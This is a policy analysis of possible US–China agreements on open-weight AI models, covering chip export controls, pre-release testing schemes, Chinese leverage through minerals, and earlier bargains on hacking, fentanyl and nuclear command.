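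The November rule will provide a better test. If scarcity drives publication, then once Moonshot loses rented computing, it should shorten or drop the period in which it sells access to a model before publishing it. Z.ai and DeepSeek should change less, because they have worked with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If companies publish mainly to win users, the rule should affect how often they release models but not how they release them. The results will be hard to interpret before late 2027, because Moonshot may have few new models to release.

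Whether scarce computing power encourages open release also affects what the United States should offer. If it does, easing export controls might lead some Chinese developers to keep their best models closed, even if Beijing promised nothing. If it doesn't, easing them would give China more computing power without changing what its developers release.

### What Washington can ask for

American policy favours open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as valuable for innovation and American influence abroad, and let developers decide whether to publish their models. OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month, and Nvidia and Google also publish weights. The House chairmen want more American alternatives to Qwen and Kimi rather than fewer open models.

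The November chip rule removed the last formal American control on exporting weights, a month after China proposed export licences for the weights of its largest models. The control was a 2025 rule on closed models' weights that the Commerce Department had long since stopped enforcing, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records its deletion. An American official who asked Beijing to control open weights more tightly would be asking for something Washington does not require of its own developers.

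Washington could try to avoid the contradiction by proposing that both countries limit open models above a certain level of hacking ability. But the strongest American models are closed, and the strongest open ones are Chinese. A limit set just above the best American open model would barely affect American companies while stopping Moonshot's next release. Chinese negotiators would probably respond by asking for limits on closed models too.

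Testing before release is an easier request, because the United States already has a scheme for it. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

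The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for developing, publishing or releasing a model. If Washington asked Beijing to encourage Chinese developers to submit models voluntarily, it would be asking for what it does at home. A request for compulsory tests would go further than the order, but would still be easier to defend than a request for a ban, because developers could publish any model that passed.

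Chinese officials could reply that the American scheme is less voluntary in practice than the order's text suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a 2026 repost of a CNBC report, cites two people who told CNBC in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The Americans could hardly call their system light while asking China to copy only what the order says.

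Voluntary testing also protects less when the model is open, because nobody can withdraw published weights if the testers miss a danger or the developer ignores what they find. Thirty days would still be a clear improvement on the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights, especially if testers could begin before the launch.

The two countries would have trouble sharing tests, because no Chinese developer is likely to give the NSA an unreleased model and the NSA will not show Chinese officials a classified benchmark. Each government could instead test its own developers' models and tell the other which abilities it tested for and what result would lead it to ask for a delay. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices could lead to this arrangement, which would not require the United States to give up any chip controls.

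## Chinese pressure on American AI policy

China has more influence over the United States through minerals than through AI models. Its controls on rare earths helped it win concessions on technology in 2025, though they did not stop the United States from restricting chip rentals in November 2026. Many American companies now rely on Chinese open-weight models, but China can withhold only future versions because the companies already have the weights they use.

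### Downloads, derivatives and use

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, which counts a download each time a computer requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. They also counted derivatives (new models made by fine-tuning or adapting an existing one) and the text open models processed on OpenRouter. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford's broader count of downloads. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* gives the period covered by Hugging Face's often-quoted figure of 41 percent.

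| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all models | August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| Downloads of large language models | February 2025–February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | DonanımHaber |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023–March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | 70% | Not given | Lambert and Brand |
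| Text handled by the top open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Not given | Lambert and Brand |

The first two rows probably differ so much because they count different kinds of models, though Chinese developers also gained ground between the two periods.

A Hugging Face report of August 2026 has the newest figures, which are for individual companies. In 2026, people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from the site about 2.045 billion times, Google's models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own total of more than 3 billion includes earlier years and other platforms. Fortune (2026) also reports Alibaba's claim of over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counts 151,448 on its own site, about half as many, in a passage that Constellation Research quotes.

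A model's share of downloads can differ widely from its share of use, because a programmer's automatic tests may download the same small model hundreds of times a day, while a large company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Small models therefore dominate the download totals. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for about 1 percent. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meaning of sentences, which was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

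OpenRouter comes closer to measuring use, because it counts the text that customers pay to have models process. Around mid-2026, its six most popular models were all Chinese and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But people go to OpenRouter partly to compare prices, so cheap models probably do better there than among companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The same article reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, but some of those models were not Chinese. These figures show that Chinese models lead among open ones, but not what share of all business AI use goes to Chinese models.

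### Who builds on them

The House committees' report of 20 November has the most detail on American companies. Airbnb told investigators that customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Airbnb had downloaded the model used for those exchanges only once, that download would account for about 29 million exchanges a year. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned of Kimi's role in Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor, only after an outside developer identified it.

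American companies that switch to Chinese models usually do so because of price. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder called ten times cheaper in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3, Homeland Security Newswire reports. The Japanese laboratory Abeja, also with government funding, built a model on Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published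 on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were based on Chinese ones, up from 1.2 percent in 2023. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, but the figures come from a Korean think tank.

### What Beijing could cut off

Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with a Chinese developer and have paid none, so Beijing has no account to close. It could cut off customers who use a Chinese developer's own API, but many American companies instead pay American hosts such as Featherless, which keep the data in the United States.

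Beijing could withhold the next version of a model, which would harm American businesses, but gradually. A company would notice little at first, then fall behind competitors with newer models, and it would have to fix any faults itself. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, so replacements would be worse or more expensive.

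The October draft on model exports showed foreign customers that Beijing might one day restrict their access to Chinese models, although it promised automatic licences for open releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing can stop exports, not a decision to do so. Such a reminder can also drive customers away. Cursor has told Congress it may stop using Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026). The risk may not be its only reason, because its new owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models, according to Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026).

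### Minerals and the trade truce

Minerals give Beijing more leverage because manufacturers constantly need new supplies. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and defence companies use all three or products made from them.

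In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to President Biden's expanded chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and extended the restrictions that October. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and export limits on "any critical software", according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. He and Xi settled the dispute in Busan at the end of October. Beijing agreed to suspend its newest controls for a year, and Trump cut tariffs on Chinese goods. In November, China also suspended its ban on exports of the three minerals.

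The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. The two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 as Xi arrived in Washington that September, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026). The US Trade Representative said in Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026) that the United States had first considered an extension of three to six months and that China had wanted a longer one. China's preference for a long truce suggests that it also had something to lose if the truce failed.

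The suspension of the minerals ban had its own end date, 27 November, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Civilian buyers still need Chinese export licences, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports, so Chinese officials can slow shipments without announcing anything. American officials have already complained that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly.

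Bloomberg's *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) described an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. In China's view, the November rule on rented chips broke that bargain, although Washington said it was only closing loopholes. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, but a week later the ministry gave up its easiest chance to carry them out, at least until January.

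One possible reason is that Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. But Huang returned only hours before the ministry's announcement, and officials could have planned the new date much earlier, since it brings the minerals ban roughly into line with the rest of the truce. Reimposing the ban would also have put the tariff relief at risk. Washington gave little in return, and on 25 November it announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

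Beijing may also worry that this influence will fade. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the minerals it needs within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, expected the Americans to keep returning to China for magnets. Earlier reporting supports Wu's view, at least in the short run. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported a year earlier that Western governments were paying to move refining back to their own countries and restart idle production sites, but that nobody expected large-scale output within twelve months.

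### TikTok and the export catalogue

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. Later that month China's ministries added technology for recommending personalised content to the export catalogue. ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to hand over the algorithm that chooses which videos people see, which was TikTok's main attraction for a buyer. An American buyer could still have acquired the brand and the users without a licence.

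Trump's order lapsed under Biden. In 2024 Congress passed a law that again required a sale, by January 2025. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it. By early April a deal was close, but ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve it after the new tariffs, and Trump granted another delay. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, China promised at Busan to work with the United States to resolve the TikTok question properly, as part of the same package as its suspension of export controls. In January 2026 a company controlled by non-Chinese investors took over the American business. ByteDance kept a minority stake and licensed the algorithm to the new company.

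The catalogue had given Beijing influence over the timing and terms of a sale that American law required, because ByteDance had kept the algorithm private. A licence requirement would give Beijing the same kind of influence over an American company that wanted to buy Moonshot's unpublished training methods, but not over one that had already downloaded Kimi K3.

### American chips and models inside China

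In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, according to Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well*. Most Chinese data centres take some state money, so the guidance covers much of the market. Local governments also cut energy bills by up to half for some large data centres, because Chinese chips use more electricity. Beijing did not publish the guidance as a regulation, so it can make exceptions when Chinese chips run short.

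This reduces Nvidia's sales, which gives the company more reason to lobby Washington for permission to sell better chips. China's main aim was probably self-sufficiency, with any effect on American policy a side benefit.

Chinese limits on American models put much less pressure on Washington. In the summer of 2026, Chinese authorities warned about security "back doors" in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and Alibaba ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products from 10 July, according to the Bulgarian site Money.bg. Anthropic does not officially sell in China, so it had little business there to lose, and the order probably hurt the Chinese engineers who preferred its tools more than it hurt the company.

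### Did the pressure change American decisions?

The best example involving AI is Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In April 2025, the month of China's first rare earth controls, Washington began requiring licences for the H20 and sales stopped. After trade talks on rare earths in June, the administration said in July that it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the decision was part of the deal on magnets. Because his department is responsible for chip licences, his statement is stronger evidence of a link than the timing alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump personally, and some officials wanted Chinese developers to keep using American chips, so minerals were probably one reason among several.

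At Busan, Washington also suspended a month-old rule that had extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it. Beijing suspended its October controls in return. The timing and the exchange suggest Chinese pressure, though the rule covered all kinds of technology, not just AI. The case for Chinese influence on the December H200 decision is weaker. Washington may have offered the more powerful chip because Beijing was turning away weaker ones, but Nvidia's lobbying and the government's 25% share of the revenue explain the decision at least as well.

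Trump granted TikTok its first delay on his first day in office, before the tariff war began, and he believed the app had helped him with young voters. Chinese pressure therefore doesn't explain why he wanted to save the app, though it helps explain why the sale took another year.

American officials may also have delayed announcing the ban on DeepSeek in federal systems to avoid a quarrel before Xi's visit to Washington. They issued the order in July but published it only in October, almost four weeks after the visit. They may instead have wanted agencies to remove the software first. The order was in force before it was published, so Beijing gained at most a delay in the publicity.

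The November chip rule is the clearest case of Chinese pressure failing. Washington announced it just before a summit and eleven days before China's minerals ban could have returned, when that pressure should have had the most effect. Domestic politics better explain the rule. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief that month, and the Commerce Department was under attack in Congress for letting chips reach China, Global Times reported.

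American dependence on Chinese models is not known to have determined any of these decisions, but it seems to restrain Washington less visibly. Even the House chairmen's recommendations would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees had already acknowledged that these models can be cheaper and easier to customise. Those advantages made American companies want to keep the models without any threat from Beijing.

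### What Beijing would lose by closing models

Open-weight releases give Beijing influence mainly while they continue. Developers in Seoul and Tokyo keep choosing Chinese models because they expect another good one in a few months, and the World AI Cooperation Organization's members may expect the same. If Beijing stopped releases to put pressure on Washington, users would keep their old copies and start looking for another supplier. Once they had switched, the threat would be hard to repeat. American companies would also have less reason to oppose restrictions on Chinese AI.

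Beijing would lose much less from a narrower restriction. It could hold back only models above two trillion parameters and keep nearly all of its lead in downloads, because models above 100 billion make up only about 1 percent of downloads. Most derivatives probably come from models below 100 billion, which people can adapt cheaply. The loss in business use would be larger, because companies like Lindy want strong models, but DeepSeek-V4 is below the two-trillion limit. The losses would grow as developers' ordinary releases passed that limit.

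In talks, Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse a general limit on open weights, but less reason to refuse a limit on a few of the largest or most dangerous models. It would have even less reason to refuse testing before release, provided that most models passed. Beijing would probably want computing power in return. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing to come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027.

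But China can also offer minerals in exchange for computing power, as it did in 2025. American manufacturers want reliable supplies of magnets and gallium now, and Beijing can promise them without asking Moonshot or Alibaba to restrict their models. As long as Washington accepts this trade, Beijing has little need to offer limits on Chinese models.

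## Earlier US–China agreements and whether they changed Chinese rules

China has changed its rules at American request before, most clearly on the synthetic opioid fentanyl. In 2019 it put the drug's whole chemical family under legal control, after Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump that it would. Since November 2025 it has also required licences to export some of the chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl. Two other agreements are weaker precedents. Chinese commercial hacking was already falling when Xi promised in 2015 not to support it, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not require either government to change anything. A limit on open-weight models would meet fewer of the conditions that helped with fentanyl, and any model released despite the limit would stay public permanently.

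### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In 2015 the United States asked China to stop stealing business secrets that could help Chinese companies compete, but not to give up spying altogether. On 25 September, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" such theft through hacking. Each side also promised timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues.

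The Obama administration had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, its first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and press leaks just before Xi's visit suggested that Chinese companies might be sanctioned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* judged that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked.

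FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined whether China was keeping the promise nine months later. The American security company had tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters report, published by Fortune as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), took the drop as a sign that Beijing was keeping its word.

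But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. It attributed the longer decline partly to Xi, who was bringing scattered hacking units under central command and whose anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends. It also gave credit to security companies for publicly exposing Chinese operations and to Washington for beginning to punish them. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed.

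The numbers started falling soon after the charges against the five officers, so the timing fits American pressure better than it fits the agreement. It fits Xi's reforms equally well, because he had taken charge of a new leading group on internet security that February. FireEye's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The data also has gaps, because FireEye mostly saw its own customers' networks. The blog emptywheel (2016) objected that the company did not show where the decline had occurred, and that recent figures could rise as victims discovered old break-ins. The count would also have fallen if hackers had learned to hide better. Still, FireEye had little reason to invent a decline, since smaller attacks meant less work for its investigators. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast by more than $60 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking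 causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016).

One hacking group stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using hijacked American servers, and went on to attack victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. At least 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. An American official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* was not ready to say China was fully complying.

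The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing companies' secrets on behalf of China's security ministry. Even then a breach was hard to prove, because the promise depended on the motive for the theft. FireEye had pointed out that stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve an army or a company, and that outsiders seldom see who uses it.

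### Fentanyl, from the drug to its ingredients

By 2018 China had controlled 25 variants of fentanyl one at a time. These bans worked, in that American seizures of a variant fell once China outlawed it, but chemists could alter a few atoms and sell a new variant legally. American officials therefore asked China to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class.

Chinese drug officials were already adding controls of this kind. DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of New Psychoactive Substances/fentanyl-class Substances* (2017) records that the National Narcotics Control Commission put four other synthetic drugs under control in 2017. The police ministry did the same in February 2018 for NPP and 4-ANPP, two chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018).

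At a dinner with Trump in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Xi agreed to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The two were trying to stop a trade war, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Xi Tells Trump China Will Schedule Fentanyl* describes the promise as one part of a package. Trump postponed a tariff increase due in January. China announced the rule four months after the dinner, and it took effect on 1 May 2019.

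The fentanyl case is better evidence of American influence than the hacking case. The American request came first, the Chinese rule matched it, and few people in China misused fentanyl, so a domestic motive doesn't explain the timing well. Beijing also granted the request while rejecting the accusation behind it. *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that on the day of the announcement, a senior Chinese drug official insisted that his country could not be the main source of America's fentanyl. Beijing could likewise restrict some open-weight models without conceding that Chinese AI is dangerous.

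The reward ended on 10 May 2019, nine days after the rule took effect, when Trump raised tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods, but China kept the rule.

Very little finished fentanyl now reaches the United States directly from China. Traffickers in Mexico instead made the drug from imported precursors, and when governments controlled one precursor, the traffickers switched to another. DEA slides describe a switch from the precursor NPP to another, 4-AP. In late 2018 and early 2019, governments reported 32 cases involving 30 kilograms of 4-AP bound for Mexico from China and other places, enough to make 57 kilograms of fentanyl. Senders labelled packages as food, gifts or glass bottles.

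Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018) reports the death toll for 2017, before the class control. By 2021 synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were killing about 70,000 Americans a year. The rule may have slowed the increase, but it did not solve the problem Washington wanted it to solve.

Cooperation also depended on the wider relationship between the two countries. China suspended its anti-drug talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Talks resumed after the Woodside summit in November 2023, and within a year China had placed controls on 55 more synthetic drugs and precursors, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The 2019 rule stayed in force even while the talks that had produced it were suspended.

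### The tariff bargain of 2025

In 2025 Trump again pressed China over fentanyl, this time with a tariff on Chinese goods that reached 20 percent. After meeting Xi in Busan that October, he agreed to halve it. The reduction took effect on 10 November (EY, 2025). On the same day China began requiring licences to export 13 precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada (text of the announcement in Geopolitechs, *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal*, 2025).

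The new licences required little of Beijing. The system already existed for exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, according to Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals to export control list* (2025), so officials only had to extend two lists. Factories could still ship the 13 chemicals anywhere else without a licence under these rules. The choice of countries is also strong evidence that the talks caused the change. A promise to Trump would explain why officials checked shipments to Mexico but not Guatemala, which a general concern about drug-making would not.

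In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose tariffs did not allow them. Mondaq's *SCOTUS IEEPA Decision* (2026) reports that the fentanyl tariff ended within days. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said in Business Standard's *Xi Jinping gains leverage ahead of summit with Trump after tariff reversal* (2026) that the ruling put China in a much stronger bargaining position.

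China expanded its export controls on drug precursors when it could have let its side of the bargain lapse. It added three precursors in May, a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, and two more on 22 September, two days before Xi arrived at the White House. ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) puts the total at 18. Beijing seems to have found these additions an easy way to improve the mood around a summit. It may also have expected Trump to find another legal basis for tariffs, since his administration announced a replacement immediately, so the additions don't show that China would have acted without pressure.

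Nobody has yet measured how the licences have affected the trade. In September 2026 the US government was still urging China to act more aggressively. American overdose deaths had been falling since 2023, well before the licences began, so it would be hard to attribute a further fall to them, just as it was hard to attribute the drop in hacking to the 2015 agreement.

### A nuclear statement that required no new rule

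The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department arms control official, asked China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had supported human control of powerful weapons in general terms at the United Nations but avoided a direct pledge, according to experts cited in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. In Lima that November, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

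No reward or penalty attached to the request is publicly known, and China probably didn't need one, since Xi did not want AI to launch China's nuclear missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that China's command system already reserves that authority for the top leader. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to let AI make the launch decision, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

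The statement has no measurable effect, because it created no inspections and neither government can look inside the other's command posts. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls it an encouraging precedent but notes that it left the commitment undefined. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is all the statement covers, from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command and communications. For example, software could misread radar signals and lead a president to believe an attack was coming, even though a human would still decide whether to fire back.

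Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, but that is weak evidence that the promise will last, because keeping it takes no effort. The agreement on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 would be harder to keep.

### Five conditions, and how open weights compare

Five conditions help explain why China acted in some of these cases and how much its actions achieved. The table scores each case on these conditions, along with a limit on publishing the most capable open-weight models. Fentanyl has two columns because the 2018 and 2025 bargains worked differently.

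| Condition | Hacking, 2015 | Fentanyl drugs, 2019 | Fentanyl precursors, 2025 | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Limit on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public |
| Low domestic cost | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible reward or penalty | Yes | Partly | Yes, until February 2026 | None public | Available, not publicly offered |
| Chinese agency already in favour | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
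| Result outsiders can observe | Partly | Yes | The rule, but less of the trade | No | Yes, but too late to undo |
| Chinese response | A promise that Washington says China broke | Binding rule, still in force | Binding rule, extended twice | A statement | No change traceable to the talks |

No American official has publicly named a rule that China should adopt on open weights. Officials have complained about misuse and proposed exchanging testing practices, but a Chinese ministry could not turn either into a regulation as easily as it did the American request to control every fentanyl drug. The lack of a specific request is the easiest of the five conditions to change, because it needs only a decision in Washington.

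A bigger obstacle is that a general limit on open models would hurt Moonshot, Alibaba and their many users, whereas the chemists who sold fentanyl variants had no powerful allies in Beijing. If Washington asked China to limit only a few of the largest or most dangerous models, the score would rise to "partly".

The US government could offer licences for rented chips as a reward, but it has not publicly tied them to open weights. Chinese officials have reason to doubt such an offer, because Trump raised tariffs days after they delivered the fentanyl rule in 2019. A court cancelled the terms of the next fentanyl deal in 2026, although that decision favoured China.

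On the fourth condition, some Chinese officials want more control over AI models, but not quite the kind Washington would want. TC260 has no power over releases, and the Commerce Ministry, which licenses exports, has promised to approve open releases automatically. By contrast, China's drug officials had been adding substances to their lists for years before Trump asked them to add a whole class.

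The release of open weights is easier to observe than a shipment of precursor chemicals. Anyone can see within minutes that Moonshot has published a model, while a customs officer has to open a box marked "glass bottles" to find the precursor inside. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a Chinese laboratory had properly tested the model before release or secretly given the weights to a favoured customer.

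### How far three cases can take the argument

These cases can't prove that the five conditions cause China to act. All three ended in some kind of agreement, so they leave out the requests that Beijing refused. If many refused requests were also specific and easy to grant, those two conditions would predict much less than the table suggests. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only four past bargains, far too few to tell which conditions matter most. Hindsight also affects the scores, because a concession can look easy once a government has made it.

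The five conditions leave out an agreement's wording and setting, which may explain China's behaviour in 2024. In September, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul backed a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign, GZERO Media reported. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar idea in Lima. The drawbacks for China and the views of Chinese agencies can hardly have changed in between. But the Seoul text was broader, covering all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and Xi may have preferred to make the commitment beside an American president rather than as one of dozens of signatories. Wording and setting could also matter for open weights.

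The comparison with fentanyl is also limited because chemicals get used up. Traffickers who turn 30 kilograms of 4-AP into fentanyl must buy more for the next batch, so a late control can still reduce future supply. Stopping nine of every ten shipments would leave drug-makers with a tenth of the ingredients, if smugglers found no other route. But if Chinese regulators stopped nine of ten equally capable models, everyone could still download the tenth, which is almost free to copy and which its developer cannot withdraw.

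Beijing also can't restrict open weights only for particular countries, as it did with precursor chemicals. A factory that needs a licence to ship a chemical to Mexico can still sell it to Brazil without one, which is partly why the rule cost Chinese producers little. A model that people can download in Brazil will reach Mexico the same day, so a limit has to apply worldwide, and Chinese developers would lose users everywhere.

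Lapses in enforcing a limit on open weights would also do more lasting harm than lapses in anti-drug cooperation. When China suspended its anti-drug talks for 15 months, officials could later resume much of the work because shipments made in the meantime supplied traffickers only for a time. If Beijing stopped enforcing the limit for a single month after a quarrel over Taiwan, the models published that month would still be in circulation after the quarrel ended.

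## Proposals for an agreement on open-weight models, and what specialists expect

Neither government has published a proposal for limiting open-weight models, so the ideas come from researchers, former officials and commentators. They range from comparing test methods to keeping some weights closed permanently. Most specialists expect the talks to start with exchanging information, and some think they should go no further for now. Shared tests before release would achieve more, but outsiders could check only part of the process.

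One official remark comes close to addressing open-weight models. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Taken literally, this aim rules out publishing weights at all, since anyone, including criminals, can download them. He may have meant only closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed both governments that spring.

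### Five possible measures

The table lists the measures from least to most demanding. No official has said what either country would offer in exchange for them, so the two middle columns are inferences from each country's current rules.

| Measure | What China would change | What the US would do in return | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Let its testers explain their methods | The same | Little, unless the testers publish |
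| Warning of incidents involving open models | Require companies to report serious incidents | Require the same of American companies | Whether warnings match incidents that later become public |
| Common tests before release | Make publication depend on a test | Test American open models too, and let models that pass into its market | The results, which anyone can check once the weights are public |
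| Delay above a capability threshold | Hold back the automatic licence for a fixed period | Ask the same wait of American developers, and perhaps license rented chips | The publication date, but not always when testing began |
| Shared limit | Keep some weights closed | Accept the same limit, and perhaps one on closed models | Any public breach, too late to undo it |

Sharing test methods would be easy for Chinese developers, who would not have to change any release. Deciding which officials should do the sharing would be harder. Asia Society argues that neither government has a body with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The American testing centre, CAISI, has the skill but cannot stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, though in July it published an evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. China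 has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

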